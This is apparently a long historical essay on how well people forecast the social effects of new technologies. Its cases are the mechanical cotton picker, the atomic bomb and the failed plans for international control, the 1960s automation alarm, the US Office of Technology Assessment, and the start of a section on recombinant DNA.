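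Displaced workers received very little support. Proposals to retrain them or help them move failed, although in 1962 Congress approved such aid for people who lost their jobs to imports. The federal minimum wage did not cover farm workers until 1967, and unemployment insurance excluded most of them until 1978.

### The four questions

People foresaw the cotton picker long before it worked. In 1936, they still doubted whether the Rusts or anyone else could make it cheap and reliable enough to sell.

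The forecasts of the mechanical cotton picker's social consequences were unusually good. Wallace and Ogburn both identified who was at risk, and Ogburn also said where they might go and what might happen to Southern politics. Neither expected a war to draw so many workers away before the machine was on sale.

Officials seem to have accepted that the machine would replace field hands. Roosevelt endorsed the report, and the government later paid for research to make mechanisation work. Many farm experts thought that moving labour out of cotton would benefit the country, and competition from cheap synthetic fibres and foreign cotton gave them a serious argument. But this does not mean that the workers should have borne so much of the hardship.

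The government had about eleven years between the report and the first commercial machines, and more than another decade before the machines dominated the Southeast. This was the planning time Ogburn had promised. Cultural lag does not describe what happened very well, because Congress gave cotton growers the research money they wanted only about a year after its hearings. It was slow to act only for the workers, many of whom were Black Southerners whose states prevented them from voting until 1965.

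## The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1946

By the time the 1937 report left nuclear energy off its list of coming inventions, the physicist Leo Szilard had spent four years on the idea of an atomic chain reaction and had patented it. Szilard, a Hungarian who left Germany when Hitler took power, is often cited as someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted in time. Katja Grace examined that reputation in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the case study, several of his forecasts were right, but his best-known actions mostly changed less than people suppose.

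### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason, because experiments at the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists split nuclei by firing positively charged particles at them, and the nuclei, which are also positively charged, repelled almost all of the particles.

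Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his later account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could release four, and the reaction would grow by itself. Szilard had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities, but Wells's bombs were not based on any known reaction.

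Szilard applied for a British patent in June 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. He told officials there was a small but real chance of making explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as the historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

The patent does not describe a bomb, as Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains on his blog, Restricted Data. In Szilard's main example, neutrons passed back and forth between carbon and beryllium. Each reaction would have set off only one more, so the chain would not have grown, and the reaction required a double neutron, which nobody had observed. Szilard did not know which element would work, though in a passage he cut from the final version, he named uranium and thorium as examples of the unstable kind he needed.

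Wellerstein thinks a sensible official in 1934 could have dismissed all this, and he seems to be right. The officials did not know about fission, so they could not pick out the correct sentences as a reader can today. Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from a secret patent. Weart thinks he wanted some control over how others used the idea, while Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that he wanted to interest the British military. The patent achieved neither, and on 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. That same week, chemists in Berlin were writing up the experiment that revealed fission. Szilard reinstated the patent in January.

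### The attempt to keep fission secret

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. Szilard, by now in New York, realised this could be the reaction he had been looking for if the split also released enough neutrons. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject so that German scientists could not use their results.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

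By mid-March 1939, Szilard and Fermi had both measured neutrons coming from fission. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then recruited leading British physicists, the editor of the main American physics journal and a rival laboratory in Washington to the secrecy effort. They expected the journal *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

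The plan also depended on Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already published that fission releases neutrons. In April, Joliot-Curie replied to Szilard's friends that their proposal was very reasonable but came too late. He believed in open science, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. As far as the group knew, the request came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. The French had also seen an American press release that wrongly suggested the Washington laboratory had already announced the same result. That laboratory had found a different, harmless effect and had since promised to withhold its work.

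On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number makes a chain reaction look possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, with better results. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked for the figure to stay secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper on making a new element from uranium. That element, later named plutonium, was the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. In June 1940, two Berkeley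 physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step of the same process. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them.

Weart concludes that late secrecy was far better than none. Grace, who is more cautious, thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but it would have fallen far behind the American one anyway, for unrelated reasons.

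### The Einstein letter and the Frisch-Peierls memorandum

Szilard also wanted to alert the American government, so he helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that a single uranium bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

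The letter led Roosevelt to set up a small advisory committee. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, the army's representative at an early meeting suspected that the émigré scientists were after money for their own research, and offered them $6,000 for graphite. The committee did little for the next two years. Wellerstein and Grace both conclude that it did not cause the American project to accelerate later.

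The stronger push came from Britain. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, considered a bomb of pure uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily. They had noticed that physicists were thinking about the wrong material when they imagined a bomb weighing tons and made of natural uranium, which is only about 0.7% uranium-235.

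In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. A larger lump has more volume for its surface area, so a smaller share escapes. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and the reaction keeps growing. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the pair's estimate of this mass as 600 grams and the modern value as about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that neutrons were much more likely to cause fission than they are. This mistake made the bomb look easier to build, which can only have helped their case.

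They also predicted that wind would carry radioactive material for miles and kill people, so Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and might not want to use it. But if Germany had the bomb, no shelter would protect people from it, and the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar one. They therefore recommended building it even if Britain never meant to attack with it. The government set up a committee to study the idea. It barred both men from joining because they were refugees, but they later advised the committee.

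In 1941 the committee reported that the United States could build a bomb, but the chairman of the American committee failed to pass the report on. A British visitor eventually persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research and had the authority to act. By late 1942 the United States had decided to produce bombs.

Fear of a German bomb had motivated much of this work, but Germany never came close to having one. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and other German scientists had written to their War Office about it. But if Grace is right that the German project would have fallen behind anyway, the warning was close to a false alarm. It was also the warning governments acted on most energetically, and the bomb they built in response created a new danger.

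### Warnings of an arms race

Bohr was among the first to raise this new danger with heads of government. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and discuss international control before an arms race began. He did not specify how control would work. Churchill disliked both Bohr and his proposal. Roosevelt was friendly, but in September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

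That month, Bush and his deputy, James Conant, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

The fullest warning came from seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly:

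- Secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940.
- The United States could not corner the uranium supply, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some.
- A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

The Franck Report concluded that only an international agreement could protect the United States, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought agreement impossible, it argued that the United States should delay revealing the bomb to extend its lead, because the arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

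The report had little chance of changing the decision. On 1 June, a committee advising the president had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Five days after the Franck Report, a panel of senior physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

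Forecasts about the atomic bomb from 1933 to 1946 are unusually easy to check against what happened. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need one or two decades to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: a bomb equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite would probably destroy the centre of a big city | Right about the city, but the Hiroshima bomb was equal to about 15,000 tons |
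| Bush, 1942: production will start in late 1944 or early 1945 and cost $400 million | First bomb in July 1945, at a cost of $2 billion |
| Franck's committee, 1945: others could make up the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| Groves: the Soviets will take one or two decades | Wrong |
| Franck's committee, 1945: without an agreement, only scattering cities and industry can protect the country | The government never did so on any large scale, and relied on the threat of retaliation |

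Spies helped the Soviet Union build a bomb by the date the Franck committee had predicted, so the prediction came true partly for a reason the committee did not give. The committee also had less faith in deterrence than Frisch and Peierls did. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports Frisch and Peierls's view but doesn't show how much was due to luck.

### The plans for international control

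After Hiroshima, proposals that had circulated in secret became official policy surprisingly quickly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study these proposals for lessons about technologies such as AI. They attribute the change partly to fear of the bomb and partly to the recent war, which had made people more willing to consider radical measures.

In March 1946 consultants led by Oppenheimer completed a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who oversaw the work. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could catch a government that secretly diverted material from its own plants, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no nation would gain too much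 if the system collapsed. It would supply power stations with "denatured" uranium that supposedly could not be used in weapons, but no such material existed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch changed it, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
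|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | UN authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | UN authority runs dangerous plants, but private companies can mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | US hands them over in stages | US gives them up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Left open | Swift and certain, with no veto in the Security Council | Set by each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

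Oppenheimer's group had left out penalties because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch insisted on them. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, by then commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of their uranium and of their progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before he decided whether to bargain.

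In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, so the Soviet abstention effectively ended it. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Could control have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The hardest problem was inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, and would have opened a closed society to foreigners. Any staged plan also favoured one side at each stage. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and thought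 he could catch up.

On this view, better forecasts in Washington would not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only under very different conditions, such as rough military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also cite a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

Others put more weight on American choices. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. The veto was an odd point to fight over, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, with or without a vote.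 The historian Martin Sherwin criticised Roosevelt and Churchill for not seriously considering Bohr's proposal in 1944.

The evidence about Stalin makes the 1946 plan look close to hopeless. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. He also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko's certainty may reflect hindsight, but the crash programme began before the plan was proposed. Bohr's proposal is harder to judge. In 1944 the two countries were still allies and the Soviet project was small. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the American bomb, so telling him officially would have revealed little, though he might still have wanted his own.

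### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

Forecasts about civilian uses of nuclear energy were much less accurate. In 1945 and 1946 many Americans expected cheap electricity, new medicines and new farm products, and some writers promised cars that would run for a year on a pellet of fuel. The US government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961.

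The best-known forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme. In September 1954 he told science writers at a dinner that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He did not mean that it would be free. If measuring each household's use cost more than it was worth, a company could charge a fixed fee instead, as many water suppliers did.

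Strauss's defenders, including his son, said he was thinking of fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, which the commission was then studying in secret. Strauss did not specify fusion or fission in the speech, and Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in his papers to support the fusion reading. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from atomic piles, which use fission, he repeated the prediction. So he probably meant nuclear energy in general, including fission.

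He was not speaking for the whole industry. In 1951 C. Guy Suits, head of research at General Electric, had said that atomic power would be expensive. Suits was right about the first plants. The Shippingport station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, produced electricity at several times the cost of coal power. Nuclear power later became competitive in some places, but it has never supplied much more than a fifth of American electricity.

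The optimists had reasoned from the energy in a pound of uranium, but the cost of electricity also includes the wires and the power station, and a nuclear station is costly to build. Pool found that the best forecasters of the telephone had worked out what it would cost and who would pay. The physicists who predicted the bomb could mostly skip this step, because a government at war will pay for a weapon that no business could afford.

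### The four questions

Szilard foresaw a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know what would produce one. After the discovery of fission, several physicists quickly saw that a bomb might be possible, though Fermi and Bohr still thought it unlikely. Frisch and Peierls turned the possibility into a practical proposal within about a year.

The political consequences were even clearer in advance. Bohr, Bush and the Franck committee all described the arms race before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. They explained why secrecy would not prevent it, and two of the three gave dates that proved nearly right.

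Governments accepted the forecast of the weapon but mostly did not accept the forecast of the arms race. Secrecy made this failure more likely. Truman, though vice president, learned the details of the project only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. Most of Congress and the public did not know about the bomb, so they could not debate it. The scientists could not legally appeal to them and had no authority over how the government used the bomb. Bush had considerable authority over research but little over foreign policy. The State Department adopted a version of his plan in late 1945, but Stalin's programme was already under way by then.

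The secrecy adopted in 1940 came partly in time and may have kept useful results from Germany. The attempt at international control came after the arms race had begun, and it failed. The bomb is the clearest case so far of experts who accurately described a danger to the right people in advance and could not prevent it. Even if Roosevelt had fully accepted Bohr's memorandum, international control would still have required Stalin's consent.

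## The automation alarm and official technology assessment, 1949 to 1995

In August 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned an American trade union that computers would soon run factories and put workers out of work. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By the early 1960s many Americans shared his worry, and the federal government set up a retraining programme and a commission of inquiry, but the mass unemployment he expected did not come.

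### Wiener's letter

Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. An industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should make automatic controls. He knew that the technical answer was to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells. The computer would read the instruments, move the machinery and use further sensors to check the result. Wiener thought such equipment would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave car assembly as an example.

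He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war forced employers to replace drafted workers quickly, there might be mass unemployment within two years. He had turned the company down, but he expected somebody else to have the same idea. So he offered to help the union either make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or suppress the idea.

Wiener's forecast is easy to check because he gave dates. The Korean War began ten months after he made it, and unemployment fell to 2.9% in 1953. That may not be a fair test, since Wiener probably had a larger war in mind. But the twenty-year period he gave ended in 1969, when unemployment averaged 3.5%.

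Reuther was interested, but according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's approaches to labour leaders never produced the joint planning he wanted. Reuther's union did study automation. Fourth International, a Trotskyist magazine, quotes the union's warning in the 1950s that one man would soon do the work of five. One example was a machining unit at Nash Motors that needed 80% less labour. A Ford spokesman put the reduction in direct labour at only 25 to 30%, which suggests that the most impressive machines saved more labour than was typical.

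### The Triple Revolution

Unemployment rose after the Korean War, and each economic recovery left it higher than the one before. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum about it. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the science writer Gerald Piel, the economist Robert Theobald and W. H. Ferry, who worked with a civil liberties foundation, prepared the memorandum. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and Gunnar Myrdal, who had written about the cotton tenants.

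The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation. The signers reasoned that most people can buy things only because they have jobs. If machines produced almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, displaced workers could not afford those goods, and falling sales would cost other workers their jobs too. The signers therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. They also suggested using government licences to regulate the speed of cybernation, but they did not want to stop it.

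They offered three main pieces of evidence:

- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average.
- More than 8 million people wanted work and had none, about twice the official figure, because the statistics left out anyone who had given up looking.
- Of 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

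The second point was good. The others were weaker, because output per hour often grows fast in a recovery, and the years from 1957 to 1962 included two recessions. The signers also predicted that private industry would create few jobs in the coming years and that unemployment among Black Americans would not fall much. But private employers added about nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment among non-white workers fell from nearly 10% to 6.4%.

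| | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment, yearly average | 5.5% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

Some people were sceptical from the start. A 1964 magazine article called the signers "far-out thinkers". CESJ (2012), a group that campaigns for wider ownership of capital, has put the article online.

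### The retraining programme

Congress had already acted on a milder form of this worry. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 paid for classes and on-the-job training, and gave some trainees living allowances. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, quotes a four-year plan from the period to replace skills "made obsolete by automation and industrial change", especially in areas of chronic unemployment.

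The planners intended the programme for experienced workers who had lost their jobs to machines. As the economy recovered, many of these workers found jobs without help, and officials redirected the programme to the poor and the young.

The 1966 commission said that training under the act had paid for itself in economic terms alone. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter published a more careful study, which used Social Security records to follow people who had taken classes in 1964. He noticed that their earnings had dropped just before they enrolled, often because they had lost a job. Some trainees' earnings would have recovered anyway, so comparing earnings before and after training would exaggerate its effect. Ashenfelter compared the trainees with other workers to allow for this.

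He estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by perhaps half as much after five years. Women gained $300 to $600, with no sign of a decline. A factory worker earned about $5,000 a year at the time, so these gains were useful but too small to make up for losing a skilled job. The estimates are uncertain, because people chose to enrol and may have differed from the comparison group in unrecorded ways.

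### The 1966 commission

In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law creating a commission to study automation. The Triple Revolution memorandum was at most one influence on the law, because senators had been considering proposals for such a commission since 1963. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower held a hearing on the proposals in July 1964.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had 14 members, including the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, Reuther, and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

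The members rejected the view that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and 3.2% afterwards. Outside farming, however, the rise was only from 2% to 2.5%, which was hardly a revolution. They blamed high unemployment mainly on slow growth in spending, and explained why with some simple arithmetic:

1. Output per hour was likely to grow by about 2.8% a year, so employers would need fewer hours of labour for the same output.
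2. The labour force would grow by about 1.9% a year, so more people would need jobs.
3. Average working hours were falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year, which would spread the work among more people.
4. The economy therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising.

The US economy grew by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960. Growth then sped up, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell even though companies were still installing new machines. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

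The commission compared the labour market to a queue to explain who lost out. Employers hire first the people they consider most attractive, and reach the back of the queue only when business is good. People with little schooling stood at the back, and so did many Black workers, partly because of discrimination. The commission thought stronger spending would help most people in the queue, and it had further proposals for the rest.

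| Main recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Public jobs for people who could not find work, starting with 500,000 at a cost of about $2 billion | Congress paid for public jobs on this scale in the 1970s, then ended the programme in the early 1980s |
| A floor under family income | Officials ran experiments from 1968. The House passed a version in 1970, but the Senate did not |
| Fourteen years of free public education | Never adopted nationally |
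| A national computer system to match people with jobs | Local job banks opened from 1968 |
| Permanent help for families to move out of declining areas | Mostly limited to people who lost jobs to imports |

The income floor was the most radical proposal. Under the welfare rules then in force, a family generally lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned, so it gained nothing by working unless it earned enough to leave welfare. The commission asked Congress to study a "negative income tax", under which the government would pay families below a certain income and reduce the payment by only part of what they earned. Cost estimates ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how generous the floor was.

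Reuther and four other members signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a deeper objection by comparing workers to horses. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and their number had been rising for as long as anyone had counted. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would probably have predicted further growth and recommended more spending if jobs ran short. But once cars and tractors could do the work more cheaply, no amount of spending would have brought the horses' jobs back. The reviewer thought the actual commission had avoided the question of who would receive the income if machines replaced people in the same way.

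This is a fair objection to the commission's theory, which assumes that extra spending will always create work that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. It was a weak objection to the commission's forecast, because in 1966 machines could do only a small part of what people did, and employers were hiring.

### Was it a false alarm?

Ronald Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. The alarm could still have been justified if precautions had prevented the unemployment, but the measures that reduced it most, the tax cut and later the spending on the Vietnam War, were not mainly responses to automation. Without them, unemployment might have stayed at 5 or 6%, which is serious but far less than the disaster Wiener feared. Growth in output per hour also slowed in the 1970s, when the memorandum's signers would have expected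 it to accelerate. By the 1980s a National Academies panel was arguing that the country needed to adopt new technology faster to raise employment and wages.

A more generous reading is that the alarm was right about unskilled workers and certain regions, and wrong only about the overall scale and timing of job losses. Some places did suffer severe losses. The commission reported that coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and that the number of farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Miners in Appalachia had few other employers. Many farm workers, including people displaced by the cotton picker, reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken.

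Most of these losses had already happened by 1964, so describing them took no foresight. The signers did predict that such people would be permanently shut out of work, but for the rest of the decade the evidence went against this prediction. One signer argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that growth had brought no new jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Yet in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, while it barely changed among college graduates.

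Factory employment began a long decline after 1979, and men without much education found it harder to get good jobs. Economists attribute this to imports as well as machines. Counting it as a success for Wiener or the memorandum would be too generous, because Wiener gave a date and the signers said the crisis had already begun. If being early never counts as an error, no forecast of mass unemployment can fail. Wiener and the signers were wrong about total employment but right about which workers were most exposed, though this was already fairly obvious.

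### The Office of Technology Assessment

During the same years, members of Congress complained that they could not judge technical claims for themselves. The president had scientific advisers, but Congress often had to rely on the officials and scientists who wanted its money. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Representative Emilio Daddario promoted a bill to give Congress its own experts, which became law in 1972. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, says many people also saw it as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon.

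The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technologies, much as the authors of the 1937 report had wanted a permanent board to do. A typical study went through four stages:

1. A committee chairman asked for it, or the office's board or director proposed it. The board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.
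2. Staff worked out the questions with contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups.
3. They gathered evidence, held workshops and sent a draft to outside reviewers.
4. The office delivered a report that compared the options open to Congress but did not recommend one.

The office produced about 750 publications in this and shorter forms. Its 1983 review of lie detectors probably changed policy. The Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to find officials who leaked secrets, and a House committee asked the office whether they worked. The office found some evidence for using them to investigate particular crimes but very little for screening employees in general. The administration suspended its plan the following year, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Unions and civil liberties groups had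 also been campaigning for such a law, so the review was only one cause.

The office had less effect on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect shield was very unlikely. Experts from the programme and from the Los Alamos laboratory disputed his technical claims. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director praised the paper, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called them unsympathetic to missile defence. Congress kept funding the programme for years, though with less than Reagan asked for, and no near-perfect shield was ever built.

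The office also never settled how much of its work should be early warning. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how the office's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects that needed attention. Many members of Congress wanted help with pending bills instead, and later directors concentrated on serving the committees. This made the office more useful to Congress, but an office that mostly answers committees' questions will seldom warn them about something they have not thought of.

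### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut congressional staff. OTA had a budget of about $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for OTA, said that its staff did good work but that other agencies could do the same. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that this would harm the research service, and the transfer never happened. OTA closed in 1995.

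Critics had complained for years that the Office of Technology Assessment was too slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders replied that the staff also gave briefings and testimony, and that many reports stayed useful for years. Walker's complaint is fair about bills already moving through Congress, but it applies less to early warning, because a slow study can be started sooner.

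The charge of serving one party is harder to settle. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused the office of following the interests of Senator Ted Kennedy, a Democrat, and the missile defence paper convinced some Republicans that the office's staff opposed Reagan. But its board was evenly divided between the parties, and the Heritage Foundation praised its quality controls in the same 1984 paper that accused it of bias. Two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save much of it in 1995. Still, until the office's last months, Democrats controlled the House and so chaired its committees. This gave them more say over what the office studied, which could make it seem partisan even if its findings were fair.

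Packard's argument about duplication has not held up well. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University points out that the National Academies usually recommend what Congress should do, but members often want to compare options and decide for themselves. Starting in 2002, Congress had its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, assess technologies. They published 16 assessments by the end of 2019 and opened a larger office for the work that year. The law that created OTA is still in force, but the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that doubts remain about reviving the agency, particularly among conservatives.

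European parliaments had meanwhile set up their own technology assessment offices, partly on the American model. The offices of France (1983), the European Parliament (1987), Britain (1989) and Germany (1990) all stayed open after the American one closed.

### The four questions

Wiener foresaw computers that control machinery through sensors, at a time when only a handful of computers existed. The factories without employees that he also predicted are still rare.

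Forecasts of the social consequences were much less accurate. Wiener and the memorandum's signers expected machines to destroy jobs faster than the economy could create them, but for the rest of the 1960s the opposite happened. The commission's forecast was more accurate, but it assumed that no government would again let spending grow too slowly, and in 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5% after an oil crisis and a deep recession.

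Officials accepted the milder warning, that machines would displace particular groups of workers, but rejected the prediction of mass unemployment. They had good reason, since they could see unemployment falling while the commission was sitting.

The government acted early compared with the cases of the weavers and the cotton pickers. It offered retraining within a few years of the first widespread alarm, and raised spending enough to bring unemployment down. It did less for places that had already lost their main employer. In his own introduction to the report, the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, called Appalachia evidence of "our failure to cope". The upheaval did not come, but preparing for it was not a great waste, because training and fuller employment were worth having anyway.

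## Three dangers met with precautions, 1973 to 2000

People who believe societies can prepare for dangerous technologies usually cite three successes from the late twentieth century. In 1974 biologists paused some of their genetic engineering experiments until they could agree on safety rules. From 1987 governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In the late 1990s programmers repaired computers that would have misread the date on 1 January 2000. The feared disasters did not happen, but it is clear only in the case of the ozone layer that precautions were the reason.

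### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was making it with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

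By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance, carried on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

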